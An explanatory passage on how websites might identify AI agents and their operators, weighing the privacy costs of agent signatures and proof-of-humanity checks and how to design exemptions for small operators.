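A business can identify an agent's operator without learning who the operator's customer is. Under Arbel and colleagues' proposal, the business would see which registered entity it was dealing with, but the name of the person behind that entity would normally stay hidden unless an investigator obtained it. Card payments work similarly, since a shop can accept a card while the bank keeps the cardholder's details. People in countries with weak courts would have less reason to trust this arrangement. Bandara and colleagues propose that agents state in each request whom they represent and what they intend to do, which is far more information than websites need to limit traffic.

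Signatures can reveal who is visiting a website. Millions of people share OpenAI's agent, so its signature doesn't identify any one of them. If Nora ran her own agent with its own key, any two websites could compare records and see that the same agent had visited both. She could change keys often, but she would lose the good reputation attached to the old key.

Rules for agents may also affect people who don't use agents. Arbel and colleagues say their proposal puts no new identification burden on humans acting for themselves. But a website with a duty to check agents must decide whether an unsigned visitor is an agent, and the surest way is to ask for proof of being human. Reid and colleagues note that such proof often relies on official documents, phone numbers or bank cards. People could lose the ability to read anonymously about an illness or a political movement. Limiting the duty to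 payments, bookings and similar actions would exempt ordinary reading.

Small agent operators need a different exemption from the one small email senders got. Google applied its strictest rules only to senders of about 5,000 or more messages a day. If agents could make 5,000 requests a day without signing, an operator making 50,000 could split them among 11 new identities and stay below the limit. An exemption based on what the agent does would be harder to evade. For example, unsigned agents could still look up room prices, but paying for a room would require a free credential that any operator could obtain.
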